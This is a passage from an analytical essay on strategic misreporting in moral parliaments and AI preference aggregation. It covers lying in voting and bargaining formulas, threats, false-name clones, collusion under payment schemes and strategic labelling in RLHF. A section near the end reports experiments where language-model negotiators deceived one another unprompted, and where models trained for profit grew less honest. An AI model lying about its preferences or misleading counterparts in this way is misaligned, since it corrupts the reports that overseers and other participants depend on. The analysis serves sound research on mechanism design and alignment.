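If the 51 score C at 0, A wins instead of C and they gain 0.2 each. The 49 lose 0.8 each and can't prevent it, because their scores alone can't lift any option above 49, and A has 51. The same tactic would backfire for them, because if they scored C at 0 while the 51 stayed honest, C would fall to 40.8 and A would win.

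C keeps its lead unless at least 37 of the 51 delegates lie. That threshold might protect a compromise if the delegates were people who found it hard to coordinate, but these 51 act for the same value system and would presumably all reason the same way. If they all lie, score voting gives a bare majority the same power it has under majority rule.

### Hiding diminishing returns

Bargaining formulas reward a different lie. Suppose two parties with equal weight divide one resource under the Nash formula, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first party has linear values, while the second values its share at the square root of its size, so it needs four times as much to be twice as satisfied. If the second party gets a share *x*, the Nash product is

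$$(1-x)\sqrt{x}$$

Setting the derivative of the logarithm of $\sqrt{x}(1-x)$ to zero gives $1/(2x) = 1/(1-x)$, so the second party's share is $x = 1/3$. If the second party claims to have linear values too, the product becomes $x(1-x)$ and it gets half. Its true satisfaction rises from 0.58 to 0.71, and the honest party's share falls from two thirds to a half.

Let $u(x)$ be the value a party reports for a share $x$, with $u(0) = 0$. The formula favours the party with the higher ratio $u'(x)/u(x)$, which measures how fast its reported value grows relative to its current level. A report is concave if each extra unit adds no more value than the one before. For any concave report, this ratio is at most $1/x$, and a linear report reaches that limit at every share. So no concave report gets a party a larger share than a linear one would, whatever the other party reports.

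Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, established this result for two parties dividing a single good. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, spells out the assumptions. Everyone is assumed to know that both parties want more of the good, so they can lie only about how quickly their returns diminish, and their reports must be concave. Claiming linear values is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other report whatever the other party does. If both do this, they split the good equally.

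In a weighted parliament, a delegate with square-root values who claims linear ones gets the same effect as claiming extra seats. A view with weight *p* and square-root values contributes $x^{p/2}$ to the product, where *x* is its share of the resource, so claiming linear values doubles its exponent. If the delegate has 10% of the seats and a rival with linear values has 90%, the delegate would get 5.3% of the resource by being honest and 10% by lying.

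The result fits a more general one about risk. A party is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and a concave value function implies this. In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the theorem for two parties who divide something without risk and get their worst outcome if they fail to agree. The theorem requires one bargainer to be more averse than the other to every possible gamble. It concerns real differences in risk aversion, but the formula uses only reported values, so pretending to be less risk-averse works as well as being less risk-averse.

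The same theorem holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a formula that gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Under that formula, the party with square-root values gets 38% of the resource if it is honest and 50% if it claims linear values. Switching to this formula reduces the gain from lying but doesn't remove it.

Rausser and Simon show that the theorem fails if we relax its condition even slightly. A bargainer can be more risk-averse about almost everything and still get better terms, because the Nash outcome depends on its attitude to gambles that could end in no deal or a very bad one. For example, a party that values every unit equally up to 60% of the resource, and nothing beyond that, still gets half against a linear rival. To get better terms, a delegate therefore needs to lie mainly about small shares, by claiming that a little is worth much less to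 it than a lot.

### Committing to a claim first

Gómez doubts that someone willing to lie would report only concave functions. He therefore lets both parties report any increasing function, and if their reports make the set of possible outcomes non-convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. There is no longer a dominant strategy. In an example like the square-root case, the party with diminishing returns can get anything from a quarter to a half of the resource.

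The outcome depends on who commits first. With equal weights and a fallback worth nothing to either party, the Nash formula guarantees each party at least half of its maximum reported value. Suppose the linear party irrevocably announces that it would need three quarters of the resource to be half satisfied. Unless the coin toss applies, the formula must then give it at least three quarters. The other party gets a quarter, which it values at 0.5, the same as its expected value from a coin toss for everything. It therefore has nothing to gain by resisting, and the linear party gets more than the two thirds it would get if both were honest.

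In a parliament that collects reports in sequence, a group that publishes its values early and visibly refuses to revise them could gain at the expense of groups that answer later. Sealed reports would make such commitments harder, but they wouldn't stop a group from announcing its values before the process began.

### Pretending to want what others want

With more than one resource, delegates can also lie about which one they prefer. Suppose one party assigns 0.8 of its total value to distant space and 0.2 to Earth, while the other does the reverse. If both are honest, the formula gives the first party space and the second party Earth, and each scores 0.8. If the first party instead claims that Earth is worth 0.79 to it and space only 0.21, the formula gives it all of space and 37% of Earth, to make up for the rest of Earth it supposedly gives up. Its true score rises to 0.87, and the honest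 party's score falls to 0.51.

Both parties can misreport their preferences. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two parties who divide any number of goods and can report any concave, increasing value function. For a class of formulas that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, he proved that misreporting by both parties can produce the same division as a market in which they have equal budgets, spend them according to their true preferences, and cannot plan to buy more of any good than exists. This division is an equilibrium, so neither party can gain by changing only its own report.

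In the example, this happens if both parties claim to value Earth and space equally. The formula must give each party at least half of its reported total, so neither can get more than the equivalent of one whole resource. Each therefore does best by taking the resource it really prefers. One party gets space and the other Earth, just as if both had told the truth. Many other divisions are equally good according to these reports, so Sobel's game also needs a rule for breaking ties.

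This result is only mildly reassuring, because it shows that mutual lying can lead to a sensible division, not that it will. Gómez noted in 2003 that nobody had characterised all the equilibria of this game, and that Sobel had found some with non-linear reports. The result also gives no reassurance to a party that stays honest while the other lies.

### When it pays to seem cautious

A delegate can sometimes gain by exaggerating its diminishing returns rather than hiding them. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can help a bargainer if an agreement might leave it worse off than no deal. A designer who expected every delegate to hide its diminishing returns might therefore correct in the wrong direction.

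Suppose two parties of equal weight can agree only on a draw for a whole resource. If they don't agree, each keeps a quarter and the rest goes to waste. If both report linear values, they settle on a fair draw. If the second party claims square-root values, its reported value for a sure quarter is 0.5 instead of 0.25. With *p* as the first party's chance of winning, the formula maximises

$$(p-0.25)(1-p-0.5)$$

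This peaks at *p* = 0.375, so the second party's chance of winning the whole resource rises from 50% to 62.5%. A party that dislikes gambling needs better odds before it will give up a guaranteed quarter of the resource, so admitting to square-root values helps the second party here. In the earlier example, the same admission lost it a sixth of the resource.

The economist Martin Osborne reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which bargaining is a war of attrition between parties with incomplete information. He found that a party may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. So a designer can't assume that all delegates will lie in the same direction.

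### Overstating the fallback

A delegate can also lie directly about what it would get without a deal. If two parties with linear values and weights $p_1$ and $p_2$ divide one resource, and they claim fallbacks of $d_1$ and $d_2$, the second party gets

$$d_2+p_2\,(1-d_1-d_2)$$

A delegate first receives its claimed fallback, then its weighted share of whatever is left. If two delegates have equal weights and true fallbacks of zero, one can raise its share from 50% to 65% by falsely claiming a fallback of 0.3.

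Small parties gain most from overstating their fallbacks. If a view with 10% of the seats claims a fallback of 0.2, its share rises from 10% to 28%. Each extra point of claimed fallback raises this view's share by 0.9 points, but would raise the share of a view with 90% of the seats by only 0.1. But if both parties exaggerate and their claims add up to more than the whole resource, no division satisfies both, and they may end up with their true fallbacks of zero.

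How easily a delegate can lie depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. When the parties are real groups and this point is what they could achieve outside the parliament, they know far more about it than the designer does, so they can claim outside resources they don't have. They can't do this if the designer uses the random dictator point or each theory's worst outcome, but both still depend on the scores that delegates report.

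Abdullah's grants show how a delegate could exploit the worst-outcome point. When the delegate for the view that counts all species scored the rat experiments at −50, the formula funded cash transfers, which that delegate scored at 10. If the delegate had scored the experiments at +10, the formula would have funded disease eradication, which the delegate scored at 15, for a gain of 5 points. A designer who wants to know which outcomes must be avoided shouldn't reward delegates for hiding how terrible they think an outcome is.

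### Threats

A delegate can also deliberately make the fallback worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection to the parliament in a comment reproduced in the thread. He thought the main difficulty was setting up delegates that don't negotiate quite like real agents and, in particular, don't threaten to adopt an extremely harmful policy to gain leverage over the others.

Suppose 90 delegates and 10 delegates have opposite favourites, and each side scores its own at 1 and the other's at 0. Without a deal, the lottery they expect is worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.1 to the minority. The minority then announces that unless everyone backs its favourite, it will vote for a third option, which it scores at 0 and the majority scores at −20. If the majority refuses, it expects

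$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-20)=-1.1$$

Giving in is worth 0 to the majority, so if it believes the threat, it should give in. The minority's score would then rise from 0.1 to 1. If the minority carried out the threat, it would lose only the 0.1 it expected from voting for its own favourite.

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the threat is empty because 10 votes for the harmful option would not change the result. The delegates don't know this because they expect a lottery. The pretence of a lottery protects minorities from being ignored, but it also lets them extort concessions. Even a single delegate could do this if some available option was bad enough.

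Under majority rule, a delegate can make such a threat only when the others need its vote. One participant in the thread worried that delegates would desperately buy votes from anyone who threatened to block something important, unless the rules ensured that a lone holdout couldn't cause trouble.

Threats also work under the Nash formula. Suppose two equal parties with linear values would normally split a resource in half. One of them commits to doing damage if there is no deal, which would cost its rival 0.4 and itself 0.1. With *x* as its own share, the product becomes

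$$(x+0.1)(1.4-x)$$

This peaks at *x* = 0.65. In this setting, a threat benefits the party making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more. If the other party gives in, nobody has to carry out the threat.

Requiring honest reports doesn't prevent threats, because a delegate may really intend to carry them out. The designer would have to ban some bargaining moves, even sincere ones. One possible test is whether a delegate would vote the same way if nobody could respond to its announcement. A delegate that holds out for its own favourite passes this test, while one that votes for a disaster to punish the others fails. The test is harder to apply to real groups, because a designer may not know how they would have voted otherwise.

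Yudkowsky also asked, more broadly, whether any form of negotiation would match the right answer to a moral question or was just an awkward way of approximating it. If an outcome depends on which theory's delegate makes the better threats, it's hard to see why anyone should treat it as a guide to what is right. This is a strong objection to a parliament that represents one person's moral uncertainty. It has less force when the delegates represent living people who need to settle a dispute, since a tolerable settlement can be worth having even if it isn't morally best. But people who gave in to a threat might not think the settlement legitimate.

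Another participant replied that threats might be only one example of a larger problem. If a superintelligent AI ran the delegates, they could think of many kinds of bargaining tactics the designer had never considered.

### One view under several names

Clones can arise by accident when a designer lists similar theories, but supporters of a view can also create them on purpose. For example, if three views get equal seats, supporters of one could register it under several names, each with a slightly different manifesto.

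| Names for the first view | Its share of the seats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 80% |

Counting people prevents this only if the designer can tell real people from invented ones. If 30 of 100 people support a view, adding 40 fake accounts would give it 70 of 140 seats, or half the parliament.

If every name has to share a fixed total weight, the Nash formula's clone independence removes the gain, but rounding can bring it back. Suppose a parliament has ten seats, one view has 30% of the weight, five others have 14% each, and leftover seats go to the largest fractions. The first view gets exactly the three seats it is entitled to. If it registers as six views with 5% each, each name is entitled to half a seat. The five rivals get one whole seat each, and their remaining fractions of 0.4 are smaller than the false names' 0.5, so the other five seats all go to false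 names, giving the view half the seats with 30% of the weight.

Delegates can also gain by splitting their rivals. The egoists gained when the ten utilitarian variants bargained separately, so an egoist would benefit from persuading the designer that small differences among utilitarians matter a great deal. The egoist might sincerely believe this, which would make the manipulation hard to detect.

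### What normalising scores can and can't prevent

A natural defence against exaggeration is to normalise the scores, which means putting every delegate's scores on the same scale. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) analyses a rule that rescales each party's values to run from zero to one and then picks the option with the highest sum. Rescaling prevents the crudest lie, in which any one of the 49 delegates could make B win by giving it a score of 1,000.

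Normalising doesn't stop the 51 from defeating the compromise, because their scores already ranged from 0 to 1. They reported their best and worst options truthfully and lied only about their middle option.

Normalising means that a theory can exaggerate one preference only by playing down others, which one commenter in the thread saw as an advantage. But a delegate can play down the preferences that it doesn't need to defend. In an example from the thread, two theories face a choice between A and B and another between C and D. The first theory prefers A and C, and cares twice as much about getting A. The second prefers B and D, and cares twice as much about getting D. Each theory has three points to divide between the two issues. If both report honestly, the first puts two points on A and one on C, and the second puts one on B and two on D.

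| | A over B | C over D |
|---|---|---|
| First theory, in favour | 2 | 1 |
| Second theory, against | 1 | 2 |

If the first theory has 55% of the weight, it wins A by 1.10 to 0.45 and loses C by 0.55 to 0.90. Because it has far more than it needs on A, it can report 1 point for A and 2 for C and win both, A by 0.55 to 0.45 and C by 1.10 to 0.90. Misreporting lets it win both issues with anything over half the weight, instead of the more than two thirds it would need with honest reports.

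Normalising also creates a new way to manipulate the agenda. In the example where everyone scores the compromise C at 0.8, suppose the 49 add an option E. They score E at 0, while the 51 hate it and would honestly put it at −4 on their original scale. Rescaling the scores of the 51 to run from 0 to 1 gives E a score of 0, B 0.8, C 0.96 and A 1. The totals are now 51 for A, 88.2 for C and 89.8 for B, so B wins. The 49 get this result without anyone lying, because adding an option the 51 hate so much shrinks the differences between the 51's rescaled scores for A, B and C.

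Newberry and Ord mention another method, from work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, which equalises the variance of each theory's scores instead of their range. It protects somewhat better against misreporting. If the 51 score A at 1 and everything else at 0, their scores are more spread out than their honest scores would be, so the method shrinks them more and B wins. But if they score C at 0.2, A still wins against honest opponents. The 49 could then save the compromise by scoring C at 1, which they couldn't do under ordinary score voting. Each side's best report now depends on what it expects the other to report.

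The Nash formula doesn't need normalising, but the square-root example shows that it remains open to lies about the shape of a party's values.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about rules that use voters' rankings to pick a single winner without chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order, every strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

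For example, five delegates each vote for A, B or C. The option with the most votes wins, and B wins ties. Two delegates vote for A, two vote for B, and the fifth ranks C first, A second and B last. If the fifth delegate votes for C, B wins. If it votes for A instead, A wins, which it prefers. Changing the tie-break would remove the gain from misreporting in this case, but the theorem implies that a delegate could then gain by misreporting in some other case.

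Using scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard proved a broader theorem that covers any kind of report. If a rule has at least three possible outcomes and uses neither chance nor a dictator, some voter will sometimes have no report that is best regardless of what the others do.

The theorem implies only that some voter can gain by lying in some situation. It doesn't establish how often this happens or how much is at stake. A voter may also need to know a lot about the other votes to find a lie that helps, although in the 51–49 example the majority needed to know little more than that it was a majority.

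A delegate can gain by lying even where the theorem's conditions don't hold. For instance, the theorem doesn't apply to two parties dividing a single good, because everyone already knows that both want more, yet the party with square-root values gained by lying. The theorem also covers only the reports of a fixed set of voters, not threats or false names.

A real proportional lottery with no negotiation is another exception. A delegate does best to vote for its favourite, because each vote adds to that option's chance of winning. Newberry and Ord's delegates believe they are in a proportional lottery, and a footnote suggests avoiding the theorem in a similar way, by stipulating what imaginary delegates don't know. That could prevent tactics that depend on knowing how the agent counts the votes. But the delegates who lied about compromises X and Y already believed in the lottery, and they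 lied to get better terms before the vote.

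## Preventing misreports and what prevention costs

Whether a designer needs to prevent misreports depends on what the delegates are. Newberry and Ord can sidestep the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by stipulation because their delegates are imaginary. Someone who wants an AI to run a parliament can't rely on this so easily, because whoever supplies the delegates' preferences may care about the result.

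### Whether a delegate can lie

Moral theories don't strategize, so if Kira imagines a utilitarian delegate exaggerating, she has invented the exaggeration and can leave it out. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* answered the worry about inflated claims by suggesting that, since the parliament is hypothetical, we could decree that delegates "wear their true utility functions on their sleeves". Bostrom's ban on blackmail is a similar decree.

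This is convincing for someone thinking through their own moral uncertainty. Kira wants to know what she should eat, so she gains nothing by deceiving herself about what each theory implies. If she loves pork pie, she may still be tempted to understate how strongly the animal-welfare delegates object to it, but a better voting rule wouldn't help, because she is the one applying it.

The assumption that delegates don't know how votes are really decided is harder to carry over to an AI. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would eventually realize that the lottery is pretend. If language models play the delegates, they may already have learned about the trick in training, because their training data could include the paper that describes it.

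In an AI system, people, developers or trained models supply the reports. The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that people who label training data can act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers. It therefore treats data collection as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules for participants who pursue their own ends.

| Who or what the delegates are | Source of their preferences | Can the designer stipulate honesty? |
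|---|---|---|
| Theories one person imagines | That person's judgement | Yes, apart from self-deception |
| Theories a developer writes into an AI | The developer's scores | For the delegates, but not for the developer |
| Representatives of living people | Surveys, votes or behaviour | No |
| Trained models that speak for theories or people | Instructions and training | Only if the training works |

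People who dismiss strategic misreporting and people who worry about it mostly have different parliament designs in mind. The hardest case to classify is a developer who scores options on behalf of ten theories. Outsiders can check some of those scores, such as whether a total utilitarian values a second happy planet as much as the first. But few theories specify how much worse it is to break a promise than to tell a lie, and a developer who wants a particular outcome can choose the number that produces it.

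### Taking the bargaining away from the delegates

One participant in the thread proposed removing the delegates' intelligence. Either each delegate would follow a fixed algorithm for accepting deals, or a single algorithm, merely inspired by parliaments, would compute the result. The Nash formula is of the second kind.

A fixed algorithm gets rid of persuasion, bluffing during the talks and any other tactics a delegate might invent. It also gets rid of threats, provided that the disagreement point doesn't depend on what anyone says they would do. But it can't detect false inputs. Under a formula, with no talks, the party with square-root values gained a sixth of the resource by claiming linear values.

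The designer could instead build each participant's best lie into the algorithm. If participants settle into predictable lies under one rule, then by the revelation principle, a standard result in economics, another rule gives them the same outcome when they report honestly. In the square-root example, both parties do best by claiming linear values, so the algorithm would treat everyone's values as linear and divide the resource in half.

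If the algorithm gives each party an equal share regardless of what they report, nobody can gain by lying, but the split also can't reflect real differences in their values. With honest reports, the Nash formula would have given two thirds to the party with linear values, which has more use for a large share. The equal split lowers the Nash product from 0.385 to 0.354, or by about 8%. Many strategyproof rules also discard information that people would otherwise have a reason to distort.

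### Inferring values from behaviour

An AI could also ignore what people say and infer their values from what they do. Actions are harder to fake than words, because someone who pretends to care about animals may have to give up meat. But people who know the AI is watching have a reason to change their behaviour. If it announced that next year's spending would determine everyone's share of the long-run future, pretending for a year would be a small sacrifice for a larger share. Rich people could also afford to spend more on pretending than poor people could.

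Records from before anyone knew about the rule would be safer, since nobody could have shaped them to influence it. But they would go out of date and leave out people who were too young to have left any. A designer who wants to represent theories can't use such records at all, because a theory has no behavior to record.

### Letting a random delegate decide

Under random dictatorship, delegates gain nothing by lying, even if nobody checks their reports. The parliament holds the lottery that defines the random dictator point, without bargaining first, and adopts the winning delegate's reported favourite option. A delegate's report matters only if that delegate wins the draw, and an honest report then secures the option it most prefers.

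In 1977, Allan Gibbard proved that there are few strategyproof alternatives to random dictatorship. His theorem covers rules that take each voter's ranking of a fixed list of options and return a lottery over those options. Such a rule is strategyproof if lying can never raise a voter's expected score, whatever scores the voter's true ranking is based on. Every strategyproof rule of this type is a random mixture of rules in which only one voter's ballot counts and rules in which only two options can ever win. If there are at least three options, and an option that everyone ranks first must win for certain, the rule must be a random dictatorship. The voters' chances of being picked as dictator can be unequal, as in a weighted parliament, but the designer must fix them before seeing the ballots.

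Aanund Hylland later extended this to rules in which voters score the options. A strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must again be a random dictatorship, so it uses only each voter's favourite and ignores how strongly voters feel about the options. Both results assume that voters may have any preferences over the options.

In the parliament where 51 delegates favour A, 49 favour B, and everyone scores the compromise C at 0.8, preventing misreports this way means that C never wins, because it is nobody's favourite. So each side expects about 0.3 less than C would have given it.

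A view with 10% of the seats has a 10% chance of getting its favourite outcome in full. That may be tolerable for a minor decision, such as what to order for dinner. But if an AI used one draw to decide what to do with every star system it could reach, there would be a 10% chance that 10 of the 100 delegates got everything and the other 90 got nothing. If the AI instead made ten irreversible decisions, with a separate draw for each, the small view would have a 65% chance of winning at least one.

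Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" for their lottery because their delegates bargain first, so a delegate may vote for a compromise. But bargaining also gave the delegates a reason to lie about compromises X and Y. Allowing negotiation therefore removes the guarantee of honesty, while forbidding it leaves options like C with no chance of being chosen.

### More room when preferences are simpler

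Rules other than random dictatorship can be strategyproof if people's preferences are limited to certain kinds. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes each possible AI response by a list of features and assumes that each person values a response by a weighted sum of those features. It shows that a rule is strategyproof if the other participants' reports determine your menu of outcomes and the rule picks the one you like best according to your own report. Your report can't change the menu, so you have no reason to misreport your preferences.

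One family of such rules decides each question separately by counting the people on each side. Exaggerating has no effect, because a vote records which side someone takes but not how strongly. Majority voting on every question belongs to this family, and random dictatorship does too in its average effects.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model can at least approximately reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship through randomness in its answers. Across thousands of small questions, a group with 10% of the weight would decide roughly a tenth. This is much milder than a 10% chance of total control, but the averaging requires many questions, so it doesn't help with a single decision about the whole future.

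They estimated people's weights from four sets of real choices and calculated how much less total welfare random dictatorship would produce than the best possible rule.

| Choices about | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot response is better | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

The losses were larger where majorities were narrower, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the loss in the worst case. Suppose 90 people would gain 1 point each from an option and 10 people would lose 100 points each. Random dictatorship chooses the option 90% of the time, although it lowers the total by 910 points. Such cases didn't arise in the four datasets, where people choosing between kidney patients or food recipients mostly agreed about which features were good and disagreed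 about how much they mattered. The losses could be larger in a parliament of moral theories, because total and average utilitarians can disagree about much more than the weight of each feature.

The same framework lets a designer guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare by adding weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In the chatbot data, this removed the worst harms but lowered average welfare. It would protect the 10 people in the example, but it also gives people a reason to lie again, because those who exaggerate how badly an outcome would hurt them may receive extra weight.

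### Payments

Economists often use payments to make lying unprofitable. The best-known method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, picks the option with the highest reported total value and charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the vote trade where a buyer would gain 10 points from a motion and a seller would lose 1, the motion passes and the buyer pays 1.

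When the two delegates bargained, the seller gained by claiming that it would lose 9 if the motion passed. Under VCG, the same lie raises the buyer's payment to 9, but the seller gains nothing, because neither delegate receives the payment. If the seller claims a loss of 11, the motion fails and the seller must pay 10 to avoid a loss of 1.

VCG requires quasi-linear utility, which means that a unit of currency is worth the same to a participant however much they already have and whatever the parliament decides. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which studies whether guarantees like VCG's survive when language models bid, limits its claim of strategyproofness to VCG auctions that sell a single item under this assumption. VCG also works with many options if the assumption holds.

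It isn't clear what a moral parliament would use as currency. Money suits living people better than Newberry and Ord's imaginary delegates, who have nothing to spend it on, and it would let the rich buy influence over everyone's future. Shares of total say, the currency in the vote trade, would be useful to delegates of any theory, but a delegation with 10 points can't pay 20 to stop something it considers a catastrophe. Payments also have to leave the system, so the designer must decide who gets the say that the payers have given up. Each unspent point also leaves a 1% chance that some delegation's favourite extreme is chosen.

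Delegates could also sell votes directly. Another participant pointed out that under majority rule, every vote is valuable when a single vote could decide the result, but the price falls to zero as soon as one vote is sold. Under a lottery, the price stays above zero because every vote changes the odds.

Even with a suitable currency, allied delegates can defeat VCG by exaggerating together. Suppose a motion would harm its opponents by 10 points and benefit one value system by 1. If this value system has a single delegate who claims a benefit of 11, the motion passes but the delegate must pay 10. If it has two delegates who each claim 11, the motion would still pass if either one withdrew their claim, so neither pays anything. The value system gains 1 point and its opponents lose 10. Delegates who share a value system have a strong incentive to coordinate like this, and a parliament has many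 such delegates.

### Vote budgets

A designer who can't find a currency could give each delegation a fixed number of points to spread over several issues. This limits how much a delegation can exaggerate, but it can still choose which issues to exaggerate on. In the earlier example with three points per theory, the delegation for the theory with 55% of the weight won both issues by moving a point from the issue it was sure to win to the other.

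Quadratic voting is a more refined version, in which casting *n* votes on an issue takes *n*² points. One vote takes 1 point, two take 4 and three take 9, so concentrating votes on one issue uses up points quickly. In a large electorate, where every vote has about the same tiny chance of being decisive, a voter's best strategy is roughly to cast votes on each issue in proportion to how much they care about it.

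Quadratic voting can still reward misreporting in a parliament with two large delegations. Suppose each theory gets 5 points. An honest theory that cares twice as much about one issue uses 4 points for two votes there and 1 point for one vote on the other. The first theory can again swap its two numbers, which also uses 5 points, and win both issues by the same margins as it did with the simpler budget. The quadratic rule discourages voters from exaggerating how much they care about one issue, but this theory gains by misreporting which issue it cares about more.

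### Learning from people who may lie

Developers already combine reports from many people when they train models on human feedback. The usual method ranks answers by average win rate, which corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count, where each person's ballot gives an answer one point for every other answer it beats. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that this method can give people a reason to misreport.

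A few labellers can change the result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 51 of 100 labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, A, C. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 151 points and B gets 149. If three of the 49 pretend to prefer C to A, A drops to 148 and B wins.

Estimating each labeller's values separately doesn't remove the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who each compare a fixed set of paired responses. As in the work on impact above, each labeller's values are a weighted sum of known features. A labeller lies by choosing as someone with different weights would.

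One example has two labellers, two features and two actions. The first labeller cares only about the first feature, and the second labeller only about the second. Action *a* provides half a unit of each feature, while action *b* provides three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labellers are honest, *a* has a total value of 1 and *b* has 0.75, so the method picks *a*. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other labeller likes it, their weights on that feature cancel. The totals become 0.5 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so the method picks *b*. The liar's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the honest labeller's falls from 0.5 to zero.

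Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make an existing method choose an almost worthless policy. But a method that prevents strategic misreporting entirely can do just as badly. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that any strategyproof method has cases in which it achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, where *k* is the number of labellers. Random dictatorship kept between 58% and 84% of the best possible welfare in the four datasets, so this bound is a poor guide to typical cases. Still, it means that a designer can't guarantee both honest reports and good results without making assumptions about the labellers.

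### The median and its price

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by assuming that the AI's policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates every labeller's weights and takes the median for each feature instead of the average. Exaggeration barely moves a median. If five people give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the median is 3, and stays at 3 if the last person reports 900 instead. The method also allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

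Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are never exact. The bound on what a liar can gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. With enough labellers and data, the chosen policy also approaches the best one. The 2025 version of the paper proves these results but doesn't test them on real labellers.

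The second guarantee holds only if the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. It won't if a minority cares far more than the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and the other 40 give it −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, so the median method promotes a feature that does more harm than good. Surveying more people with the same mix of views wouldn't change either number.

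That is a serious problem for a moral parliament, which is supposed to protect minorities on the questions that matter most to them. Jenny's two choices, about killing and about money, satisfy the assumption of independent features. Suppose 51 utilitarians and 49 supporters of common-sense morality report their values honestly. The median follows the utilitarians on both choices, so Jenny kills one person, just as she would after two separate majority votes. Exaggerating would not help the 49, because the median ignores how strongly they object to the killing. The 100 scores for this outcome add up to 20, compared with 900 for the compromise that averaging the weights would have picked.

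Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary training on pooled feedback is strategyproof if people choose without random error and the training questions match those the model will later face. If every labeller also has the same influence on every question, the training amounts to a random dictatorship. This result seems to conflict with the Borda example because their model varies its answers to reflect how many people prefer each one. If a model instead always gives the top-scoring answer, the three liars can change which answer that is.

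### How honest language-model delegates are

Telling language-model delegates to be honest may not prevent misreporting. In several recent experiments, models misled each other without anyone asking them to.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with 320 trials for each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Each side had a limit, the highest price it would pay or the lowest it would accept, and in some trials only one side was told the other's limit. Another model graded honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, with 1 for statements that were misleading but technically true. When only one side was told the other's limit, that side's average grade was between 1.0 and 1.3 with every model. In one trial, a seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

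This didn't help the better-informed side. Its opponent took between 58% and 70% of the available gain, although bargaining theory predicts that the side with more information should do better. The informed models tended to concede toward the ambitious opening offers of opponents who didn't know the models' limits. These delegates were bad at profiting from being misleading, which is a poor reason to trust them once they improve. Models trained to make more profit struck better deals but became less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining and reduced the total gain.

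Other experiments also found a lot of deception and little benefit from it. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) had a deception rate above 0.84 even when the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's messages more deceptive but didn't help it win more often. In *PieArena* (2026), which analyses 3,270 negotiations, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was correlated with a share about 3 percentage points larger, and the typical gap between the two sides was only about half a lie per message. But a gain of 3 percentage points would be large enough to make lying worthwhile if a parliament were dividing a galaxy.

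*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation between models with matching procedures like those that assign students to schools, in which participants submit rankings and an algorithm determines the matches. The procedures generally produced more stable and efficient matches. Under two of them, the models also reported their true preferences substantially more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. These results favour having delegates submit ballots to a fixed algorithm instead of negotiating, at least for models that have not been trained to win.

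However, the models' honesty didn't closely follow their incentives. Top trading cycles is strategyproof, yet it didn't always produce more truthful reports than a procedure under which a participant can gain by lying. The models may have been truthful because they tend to answer questions directly, whether or not the rule rewards it. If so, training delegates to get better results for their value systems could remove that tendency, and their honesty would then depend on the rule.

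## How extreme outcomes return through these choices

A parliament can produce an extreme outcome even if all the delegates are honest. One view may have too much weight, or the delegates may agree to a trade that gives one of them nearly everything. A bargaining formula can also favor a gamble with the whole universe at stake, and a coalition can build a new AI that ignores everyone outside the coalition.

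### A compromise that extra weight defeats

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the Nash formula to two extreme options and a compromise. The first extreme scores 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, the second extreme scores the reverse, and the compromise scores 0.7 under both. With each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the formula selects the compromise whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

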